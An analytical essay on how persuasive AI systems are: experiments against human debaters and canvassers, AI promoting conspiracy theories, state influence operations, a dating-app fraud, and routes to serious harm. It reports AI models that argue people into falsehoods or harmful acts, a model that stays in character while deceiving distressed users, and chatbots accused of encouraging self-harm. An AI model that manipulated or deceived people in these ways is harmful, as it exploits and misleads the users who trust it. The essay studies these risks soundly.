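It also avoids the question of whether an AI has intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a program that tests different versions of a web page and keeps whichever gets the most votes or sales, which may turn out to be one that uses a trick nobody chose. Some philosophers say that only a being with intentions can manipulate, while others say that the program does so in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence by someone who doesn't care whether the method reveals good reasons to the target. The program clearly qualifies under that definition, because it selects pages only by votes or sales.

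The labels matter in practice because the remedies differ. A fact-checker can expose an invented study. A notice that a chatbot works for a political campaign can reveal a hidden purpose. Neither remedy helps a user whose chatbot is nagging him, because he already knows it is happening.

### Three awkward cases

Accurate information can manipulate through the choice of what to present, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of advertising. A chatbot recommending a pension fund, for example, might tell a customer only true things but leave out the fees. A barrister also selects facts, but she doesn't manipulate the jury, because they know which side she is on and will hear the other side next. The customer thinks he is talking to an adviser, so the chatbot bypasses his judgement by withholding information he needs. If the aim was for him to conclude that the fund is cheap, the chatbot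 has also deceived him without saying anything false.

A speaker who makes forty claims in fifteen minutes is harder to classify, because the same speech could persuade one listener and manipulate another. Each claim appears to offer a reason, as in rational persuasion, but the listener can check perhaps two or three of them. If the content of the claims changes his mind, the speaker has informed him, accurately or not. If he concludes that anyone with forty arguments must be right, the speaker has exploited a shortcut in his judgement.

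A companion app might tell a lonely user every day for a year how perceptive she is, then ask her for a favour, without making a threat or telling a lie that anyone could check. She may even know that it is flattering her. Flattery is a form of charm, which is the first item on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of manipulative tactics, though the entry also reports Sarah Buss and Shlomo Cohen's view that much of this behaviour is harmless or even valuable, for example in courtship. Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship seems the most useful here. The user signed up for company, so the app breaks those terms if it uses her affection to get her to do something for its owner. Hinting that it will be less friendly if she refuses would add pressure to the charm.

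### How a persuasion experiment works

A participant rates how much she agrees with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns her either to a partner who tries to change her mind or to a control chat, in which an AI discusses a neutral topic. Afterwards, she rates her agreement with the statement again.

A control chat is needed because ratings can change for reasons unrelated to argument. People may answer differently the second time because they have had longer to think. Suppose the average rating rises from 50 to 65 among people who talked with a persuader and from 50 to 51 among those who had the control chat. The persuader's effect is then 15 − 1 = 14 percentage points (pp). Random assignment justifies the subtraction because, with enough people, the two groups will be alike in everything except the conversation.

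An effect of 14 pp on such a scale could mean that everyone moved 14 points, or that a fifth of people moved 70 points and the rest did not move. It does not mean that 14% of people changed sides.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, refined the subtraction with a statistical model. In simplified form, where each term stands for an adjustment that the model estimates:

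rating after = rating before + issue + type of persuader + number of earlier conversations + individual persuader + individual participant

The term for the type of persuader estimates the effect the researchers wanted to measure. The term for the individual persuader accounts for differences between people. In the first two experiments, 56 elite debaters held 1,030 conversations. Without the individual term, the model would treat these as 1,030 independent tests of debaters, when a few very good or very bad debaters could be shifting the average.

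### AI against debaters and canvassers

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations between persuaders and 6,923 people. Participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, the conversations covered ten British policy questions and lasted a median of 14 minutes.

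The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The experts could research the issues in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses. A later experiment brought in 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour.

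The AI systems were still more persuasive, beating laypeople by 8.2 pp, elite debaters by 4.6 pp and professional canvassers by 5.9 pp. The lead over debaters depends somewhat on how one combines the experiments, and it was 6.0 pp in the first experiment alone. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people by about 13.9 pp relative to the control chat, so the experts were persuasive too. The canvassers moved people by 6.9 pp.

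Hackenburg and colleagues then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The researchers also tested an AI that had to write at roughly the debaters' speed and length.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
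|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

Coaching did not close the gap, but slowing the AI down did. The restricted AI and the coached debaters finished level.

Holding the AI to a human length took some arithmetic, because models that receive a word limit follow it only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the limit every day. If E is the debaters' average message length, M the AI's average so far and p the share of the planned conversations already collected, the next day's target was

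(E − pM) / (1 − p)

If debaters averaged 51 words and the AI averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, its target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, so that its overall average would also be 51.

These results suggest that the AI is like a strong debater who can write far faster than any human. At a median of six turns, the unrestricted AI would write about 1,750 words, compared with a debater's 320. The rules of the chat also favoured the AI somewhat. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs might have done better. These restrictions matter because speed and length seem to account for the whole gap, although a campaign that wanted its staff to paste in long, well-informed answers could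 simply use an AI.

### Why more claims persuade more

The extra words matter mainly because they contain more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37, or one every 23 seconds of a typical conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

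Thirteen averages are a small sample, and persuaders who make more claims also differ in other ways, but other results point in the same direction. Slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned by about 12 points each, and their ratings of how well it understood them by about half that. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

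The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also seemed unable to tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

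It is still unclear why making more claims persuades people more. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data can't distinguish between. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular listener, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong the case is. The third explanation would make the AI's advantage partly manipulation, as with the speaker with forty claims, while the first two would make it closer to ordinary persuasion, though with unreliable facts.

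An earlier, larger study had already suggested that information makes AI persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain, and varied the models' size, training and instructions. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

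Later training could matter more than scale. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.6 pp, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 pp apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose a small open-weight model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 pp to 9, matching one version of the much larger GPT-4o. A developer's restrictions on its largest models therefore do little to stop other people from getting persuasive AI. The second model is also a clear example of Klenk's indifferent manipulator, because it scored replies only by their predicted persuasiveness.

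Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive, which had an effect of 15.9 percentage points, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that lying doesn't explain the effect. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing many claims quickly.

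The 2025 experiments suggest that an AI gains less from tailoring its arguments to what it knows about people than is commonly feared. Giving the models personal information made them only 0.43 pp more persuasive on average, and no version of it added more than 1 pp. This seems to contradict a well-publicised debate study from the same year. According to eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans*, GPT-4 with access to details such as age and political affiliation outdid human opponents in 64.4% of the debates that had a clear result, and raised the odds of a change of opinion by 81%. But the 81% figure compares a personalised AI with a human debater, so it includes any advantage the AI had without the personal details. The Hackenburg and colleagues figure isolates the effect of those details by comparing AI with and without them.

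### Arguing people into falsehoods

If people respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are true, an AI should be able to argue for a falsehood about as persuasively as for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. The study had no control group that chatted about something else, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in such groups.

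In the first experiment, which used a model whose safeguards had been removed, the AI raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference between the two effects was too small to be meaningful. A second experiment used the ordinary version of the model and found similar effects, with belief rising by 11.9 points and falling by 12.9. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative than participants who heard the case against it did.

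Large changes in belief were more common after arguments against a conspiracy theory than after arguments for it. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Participants also wrote a mock social media post and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by about 24 percentage points, while arguments for it produced only small increases or none. People may be more cautious about publicly endorsing a conspiracy theory than about privately suspecting it is true.

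In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them hardly changed. This was partly because the AI sometimes gathered accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. But it remained somewhat persuasive when it did defend the theory. Without the instruction, the most accurate quarter of conversations still raised belief by about 11 points. The AI could select suggestive truths and leave out the context, as a pension adviser might by not mentioning fees. This is known as "paltering", and a fact-checker who reviews every claim may find nothing to correct.

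Newer models varied widely. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. It is evidently possible to build a capable model that resists this use, but in early 2026 most developers had not done so.

After the experiment, an AI rebutted the false claims, and participants' belief fell below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the participants got the correction within minutes, and it addressed the exact claims they had heard. Someone who comes to believe a conspiracy theory outside an experiment may never get a correction.

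### From opinions to actions

For an AI that needs people to act, the ability to get them to do something matters more than the ability to change their ratings, because a changed rating harms nobody. The evidence suggests that these are partly separate skills.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which AI models asked 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and nuclear disarmament. Participants counted as signing only if they went to another website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive emails. A conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, or about 13 and 20 extra signers per 100 people. These effects are as large as those of many face-to-face canvassing campaigns,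 or larger.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across eight sets of instructions in the second. With so few data points, a modest link could easily have gone undetected. Still, the instruction to supply information was among the best of the eight for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, although it raised signing by 16 percentage points. The best instructions for getting signatures, which let the model combine every approach, raised signing by 24 points.

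Opinions shifted mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, whereas the additional signatures came mostly from those who already did. The AI was getting sympathisers to do something they had not got round to, which is much easier than converting an opponent. An AI looking for helpers in causing harm would therefore do better to find people who already agree with it than to change anyone's mind.

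The last experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared the AI with 18 professional charity canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the same charity. Compared with a control chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. The AI persuaded more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

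The AI had instructions to explain, with concrete facts, what a donation achieves. So information can help prompt action if it concerns the difference the action will make. But the sums are tiny, and people give away a pound a researcher has just handed them more readily than their own wages. Canvassers also usually work face to face, so a donor who wants to leave has to walk away from a person.

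### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same statements again, a median of ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero. There was also no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months, when participants who had talked with an AI or a canvasser were given another £1 and did not donate a detectably larger share of it than those who had not.

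The 2025 experiments found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. At that rate of decay, only about one ten-thousandth would remain after ten months, but the measured figure was about 14%. The two results come from different models and participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the change disappears within weeks and a small remainder lasts.

The remaining effect is evidence that the experiments measure something real, because people who had only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have little reason to repeat it most of a year later. But the effect is small, so someone who wanted to shift public opinion permanently would have to keep talking to people. Someone who wanted a signature or a bank transfer would need the effect to last only until the victim signed or sent the money.

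### What a paid conversation leaves out

Nearly all these participants were paid to read what an AI wrote to them. Outside an experiment, they could have stopped reading. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to find out how much difference this makes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

They built their own chatbot, with web search and an app, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, once people were used to it, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only in passing and when it fit naturally into a conversation. They chose the subject because it comes up easily when people talk about jobs, money and AI. Another group used an unaltered chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had a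 single, openly persuasive conversation like those in the usual experiments.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), which is only just distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, over ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

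The chatbot mostly lacked opportunities to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of the users it was supposed to influence had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of those users still never encountered the subject. Attributing the whole effect to the 60% who did would raise it to only about 0.06 standard deviations, but even for them the persuasion consisted of a few passing remarks. Slanted answers can change opinions if people discuss the subject. When the same researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to portray it favorably, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

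Velez and colleagues conclude that the usual experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive AI poses to democracies. This conclusion seems right for a company that wants to steer its users without their noticing, at least on a subject they rarely bring up. It applies less well to a subject that people raise themselves, or to a persuader who picks a few promising targets and gives them a reason to keep talking.

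The experiments were also in text. Humans might do better by voice or in person, where listeners can see a face and an AI's speed at producing words is less of an advantage, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. Most participants also had just one short conversation on a subject, or a few on different subjects. Repetition could strengthen the effect or make people tired of it. The weekly surveys in the eight-week trial showed no clear build-up, but the dose was very weak. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data for studying repetition, from conversations that 770 Italian adults had with AI systems in four separate waves.

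These experiments reveal least about the flattering companion. Their persuaders were strangers, or at most an assistant that participants had used for a few weeks, and they relied mainly on argument. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI might be less persuasive than a trusted friend, because messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. If the trusted friend were an AI, the same effect would make it more persuasive.

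Participants gave up only a few pence, an email address or an opinion, and nobody asked them to do something they believed to be wrong.

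## From a changed opinion to serious harm

A persuasive conversation leads to serious harm only if several more things happen. The message has to reach someone who pays attention to it. That person has to believe it, or at least want what it offers, and then act. The act has to do real damage, either because the person is in a position to do a lot of damage or because many others do the same thing. It also has to happen before anyone stops it, whether that is a bank, a colleague or the person having second thoughts. The persuasion experiments mostly tested whether people believed the message.

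There are roughly four routes through all of these steps: influencing large numbers of voters, defrauding people, holding long conversations with vulnerable users, and swaying a few people in key positions. They tend to fail at different steps.

### Mass political influence

A campaign to influence voters has to produce material, reach many people with it, change their minds, and shift enough votes to alter a result. Language models can now write the material for very little money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence campaigns that used the company's model, Claude, and whose content mostly drew little or no genuine engagement.

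Anthropic and OpenAI both grade such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure from the Brookings Institution. A campaign in category 1 stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. These six campaigns cover most of the range:

| Campaign | What the AI helped to make | Category | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operator, Kenya | Batches of 50 posts made to look spontaneous | 1 | Anthropic |
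| French advertising agency, six continents | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 | Anthropic |
| Single operator, Bangladesh | At least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 stories | 3 | Anthropic |
| Russian operator, Central African Republic | Daily content for a radio station | 4 | Anthropic |
| Iranian operators posing as journalists | Nearly 100 articles in real publications | 4 | OpenAI |
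| Russian operators, Latin America | Fake leaks, scripts for fake recordings | 5 | OpenAI |

The amount of material a campaign produced had little to do with its rating. The French agency published in about 20 languages and backed its sites with more than 250 fake commenters, but few real people seem to have noticed. The campaign in the Central African Republic did better because it had a radio station, and the Iranian one did better because editors accepted its articles. A language model can produce more material, but it doesn't supply the audience that the weaker campaigns lacked.

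OpenAI's earlier cases look much the same. None of the five operations it exposed in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI (2025) found that the main X account of a campaign called Newstop Africa had 172 followers and no post with more than four retweets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that a fake think tank linked to Russia reached the low end of category 3 in August 2026. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no "meaningful breakout" by a Chinese campaign against American data centres, although CyberScoop cautions that OpenAI, which wants to build data centres, is not neutral on the subject.

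OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes the first campaigns that OpenAI considered high-impact. The Russian operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes one fake recording that the group released in Bolivia during protests in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim.

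A false rumour about water during unrest could easily get people hurt, and this is probably the closest any of these campaigns came to serious harm. The denial shows that the claim had spread far enough to worry officials, but not how many people believed it or acted on it, and the Breakout Scale doesn't measure that either.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, but Antoniuk reports that these attracted few likes, views or replies. The same people using the same AI did much better when editors gave them access to readers.

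Some of the evidence of success comes from people with a reason to inflate it. In *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, Lautman (2026) notes that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and that in some of these reports they exaggerated their successes or took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They told their superiors that schools in Lima had followed emailed instructions from fake education officials and held events that could make Ukraine look extremist. OpenAI confirmed that articles about the events appeared in the press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one.

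OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. That suggests a modest marginal risk. However, each company sees only what people do with its own models, and Anthropic often catches a campaign before it can find an audience. A campaign that used an open-weight model might not appear in either company's reports.

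### Why mass persuasion is hard

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that people were overstating the danger of AI-generated misinformation. They thought more of it would make little difference, because the internet already holds far more misinformation than anyone reads and most people pay little attention to it. They thought better quality would also make little difference, since people who want to believe something will accept a crude fake. Personalised misinformation would still have to reach its target, and they argued that there was only weak evidence that tailoring makes political messages much more persuasive.

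Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people judge a claim by comparing it with what they already believe and considering how far they trust the speaker. When they get it wrong, he says, they more often reject something true than accept something false. He also argues that people often hold false beliefs without acting on them. One of his examples is Pizzagate, a 2016 conspiracy theory about children held captive in a Washington pizzeria. Many people said they believed it, and some left the restaurant a bad review, but very few behaved as if children were really in danger.

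One believer, Edgar Maddison Welch, did go to the pizzeria with a rifle and fire it inside, but he hurt nobody. Mercier's example is therefore reassuring if an AI would need many believers to act, but much less so if it needs only one helper.

Sceptics can add that if both sides in an election use AI to persuade voters, much of the effect should cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most changes of opinion also fade within weeks.

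In their experiments, thousands of participants changed their ratings after a chat with a stranger, which is evidence against the idea that strangers can't persuade people at all. This result fits Mercier's view better, because he accepts that people respond to arguments. But the participants were also poor at noticing which claims were false, which is harder to reconcile with his account of how carefully people check what they hear.

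The most common reply to the sceptics is that a chatbot could cheaply hold a long, individual conversation with every willing voter. Even so, changing an election result would usually take a lot of conversations. Suppose that 1 voter in 100 talks to a campaign's chatbot and 1 in 50 of those switches to its candidate. Then 1 vote in 5,000 switches, which moves the margin by 0.04 percentage points. That would have been enough to reverse the result in Florida in 2000, where 537 votes out of nearly six million decided the US presidential election, but a campaign can't count on such a close race.

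Getting people's attention is the weakest step in mass influence. Other replies to the sceptics are that an AI can build trust over time and that persuading a few decisive people may be enough. These are good replies, but they are arguments for harm without mass persuasion.

### Fraud

A fraudster has to find a victim, win their trust, and get the money before the victim, a relative or a bank objects. Usually nobody is arguing against the fraudster, and the fraud still succeeds if the victim's belief fades a week later.

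A network of dating apps shows how far AI can scale up such conversations. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to build more than 20 apps and to play many of the people users met on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 messages per person.

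Once users had used up their quota, they had to buy coins in the app to keep matching and messaging. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI characters. The rest belonged to gig workers, whom the studio hired to do things Claude couldn't, such as live video calls, so that users would believe the app was genuine. The software also faked likes and visitors and tracked which users had started to suspect they were talking to a bot.

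Mercier's point about strangers is much weaker here, because people join a dating app to meet strangers. The studio only had to give them something close enough to what they had come for, rather than win their attention for an unwelcome message.

Claude's judgement gave users little protection. Its instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed how the studio was making money. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning. In some of these, users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but Claude stayed in character.

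Anthropic doesn't estimate how much money users lost, so it is hard to tell how much the AI added. Fraudsters ran fake dating profiles long before language models, and the studio used the same techniques in many more conversations.

Fraud is usually easiest to stop at the payment. A bank can delay a transfer, an employer can require a second signature, and an app store can remove an app. The studio seems to have understood this, since it disguised its apps from the stores' reviewers. Fraud on this scale can count as serious harm, but the damage grows roughly in proportion to the number of victims, so fraudsters would have to empty an enormous number of bank accounts to threaten a whole society.

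### Vulnerable people in long conversations

A chatbot can also contribute to harm that nobody intends. For example, a distressed or delusional person might confide in it repeatedly, and it might encourage a dangerous idea or fail to challenge one. The person could then act on the idea before a friend or doctor intervenes. An assistant that tends to agree with its users could contribute to harm in this way without having any aim of its own.

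Many of the best-known cases come from lawsuits. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits against OpenAI in October over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to mental health. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another suit, in which a man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

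Eight American states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of various illegal activities. The states coordinated their suits, share the same lawyers and used large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so their complaints are not eight independent investigations.

These suits are accusations by families and states, and they don't yet establish that ChatGPT caused the harm. A complaint gives one side's account, and the plaintiffs' lawyers naturally quote the worst passages from what may be months of conversation. The full records could show exactly what the chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done without it. People who are already suicidal may be especially likely to confide in a chatbot, so some users would die by suicide even if it had no effect on them.

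A large effect could also be hard to see. The World Health Organization's figures put the global suicide rate at roughly 90 per million people a year. At that rate, about 45,000 of a chatbot's 500 million users would die by suicide each year, even if the chatbot did no harm. If it caused one additional death per million users each year (an invented figure), 500 more people would die, but the total would rise by only about 1%. If it also talked 500 other people out of suicide, the total would not change. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different chatbots, or none, and companies would probably have to share conversation records.

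Vulnerable users can be a danger to others too. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He pleaded guilty, and at his sentencing in 2023 the court heard that he had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot, whose replies encouraged him when he described his plan. The facts of this case are better established than those of the lawsuits, but the chatbot's influence is still uncertain, because Chail was mentally ill and had been trying to get close to the royal family before he started using the chatbot.

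The weakest step in this argument is showing that the harm would not have happened without the conversation. The argument is also weak as a case for catastrophe, because a lonely person in distress seldom controls anything that could harm thousands of people.

### Whether models will argue for harm

Someone could also set up such conversations deliberately, for example to recruit for a terrorist group. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests whether commercial models will help with this. In August 2025 it found that leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but that many readily agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. On clearly harmful topics, even the leading model that tried least often did so about a quarter of the time.

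*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in February 2026 with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever argued for clearly harmful acts such as mass murder and human trafficking. Google's Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did, although its predecessor had done so only 35% of the time. Gemini's rate fell from about 90% to about 25% when it was set to reason for longer before answering.

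Two of the three companies got close to zero, so a developer can evidently train a model to refuse. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the rate for Google's models rose and fell so much between versions that an old result doesn't reliably predict how a new release will behave.

Kowal and colleagues measured only whether a model tried to persuade, because trying to talk real people into atrocities would be unethical. Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro measured changes in belief. The odds of a change were on average about twice as high as with the previous model, but there were too few data to rule out chance.

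A refusal also depends on the model recognising the harmful purpose. This is easy when someone openly asks for terrorist propaganda, but the dating-app studio made it difficult by giving the model instructions that looked harmless.

### A few people in key positions

A persuader who can't sway large numbers of people may still be able to sway one person with access or authority. The persuader would have to find that person, win their trust, and get them to use their position without their colleagues noticing or objecting. The persuader can spend weeks building that trust.

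How well manipulation works depends on how many people have to agree. Suppose any one of 50 employees can approve a payment and a fraudster has a 2% chance of persuading each. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If the payment instead needs the approval of two particular people, the chance that both agree is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. These figures assume each person decides independently. In reality, one employee might report the fraudster and alert the other 49, or a manager who was fooled might persuade a colleague to approve the payment too.

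Anthropic reports several attempts to approach specific people. In one, an operator aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur army units. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the Syrian dialect and translated replies as they arrived. It also helped pick out people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment. It refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation. Claude supplied language skills and specialist labour that the operator lacked, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone agreed to become an informant.

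People linked to an Iranian opposition group tried to exploit the trust that a real activist had earned. They had an AI agent study about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and then hold live political conversations with his contacts while pretending to be him. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise. People who are wary of strangers can still be deceived this way, because the messages seem to come from a friend.

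In a third case, an operator whom Anthropic connects to officials of the United Arab Emirates compiled files on European politicians and journalists. The operator also wrote testimony for two people to give at the United Nations Human Rights Council. Anthropic describes the testimony as delivered in its overview, but writes in its account of the case that it can't confirm the testimony reached its audience.

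The Russian campaign in Latin America went furthest in finding helpers. Its operators used an invented person called Mia Clark to run a research centre, where they hired, paid and directed local researchers. OpenAI believes these employees did not know they were working for Russians. Munkittrick doubted that a machine could find the "helping hands" it would need, but this case suggests that an ordinary job offer may be enough. However, people ran the operation with help from AI, and the work looked like honest research. An instruction to do something plainly criminal would have given the employees a reason to ask who their employer was.

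There is little evidence about whether such approaches work. OpenAI, in its report on an operation that ran an outlet called Focus Lens News, rated the public activity at the low end of category 2 but said there was too little evidence to judge the operation's social engineering, meaning its attempts to trick particular people. Researchers can count a fake news site's followers, but a successful private approach may leave no public trace, and neither the target nor the operator is likely to disclose it.

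The weakest step is getting the person to do something seriously wrong. People in sensitive jobs often have training and colleagues who check their work, and they may lose their careers or go to prison if they comply.

### Which route could reach catastrophe

Persuading people in key positions is the most plausible route to catastrophe, because the damage depends on what those people control, not how many of them there are. One person with access to a dangerous pathogen or a power grid can do far more damage than a thousand fraud victims can. Persuasion would be only part of such an attack, which would also depend on the laboratory, the computers or the other people involved.

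Mass influence could also contribute to a catastrophe, such as a war or the fall of a democracy. But it would be one cause among many, and none of the campaigns that OpenAI and Anthropic have exposed came close to having such an effect.

There is no good public evidence on how often an AI can get a person in a responsible position to break a serious rule. In the closest experiments, people were asked for signatures and small donations. Some companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. A longer, more informative version of this test would have an AI spend several weeks getting to know employees who had agreed to a security test at an unspecified time, then ask them for something their job forbids.

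## Uplift: how much an AI adds to what a person could already do

Someone who already wants to release a disease needs help with the work, not persuasion. Uplift, the extra help that an AI gives them, can be written as a subtraction:

uplift = chance of success with the AI − chance of success without it

Nobody can attempt the same task for the first time twice, so researchers usually compare two groups, as in the persuasion experiments.

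As with marginal risk, measured uplift depends on the baseline, and it is hard to decide what counts as working without AI. People in the comparison group can usually use the internet, with its textbooks, scientific papers and instructional videos. But search engines now show AI-written answers above the links. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had to tell their comparison group to use a search setting that hides those answers. (An LLM is a large language model, and *in silico* means on a computer.) Anthropic compares its models with the tools that people had in 2023.

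### Relative and absolute uplift

Suppose an AI raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous project from 0.1% to 0.4%, and an expert's from 20% to 30%. The novice gains more in relative terms, because the novice's chance quadruples while the expert's rises by half. But the expert gains more in absolute terms, at 10 percentage points compared with 0.3. If 1,000 novices and 1,000 experts tried, the AI would add 3 successes among the novices and 100 among the experts.

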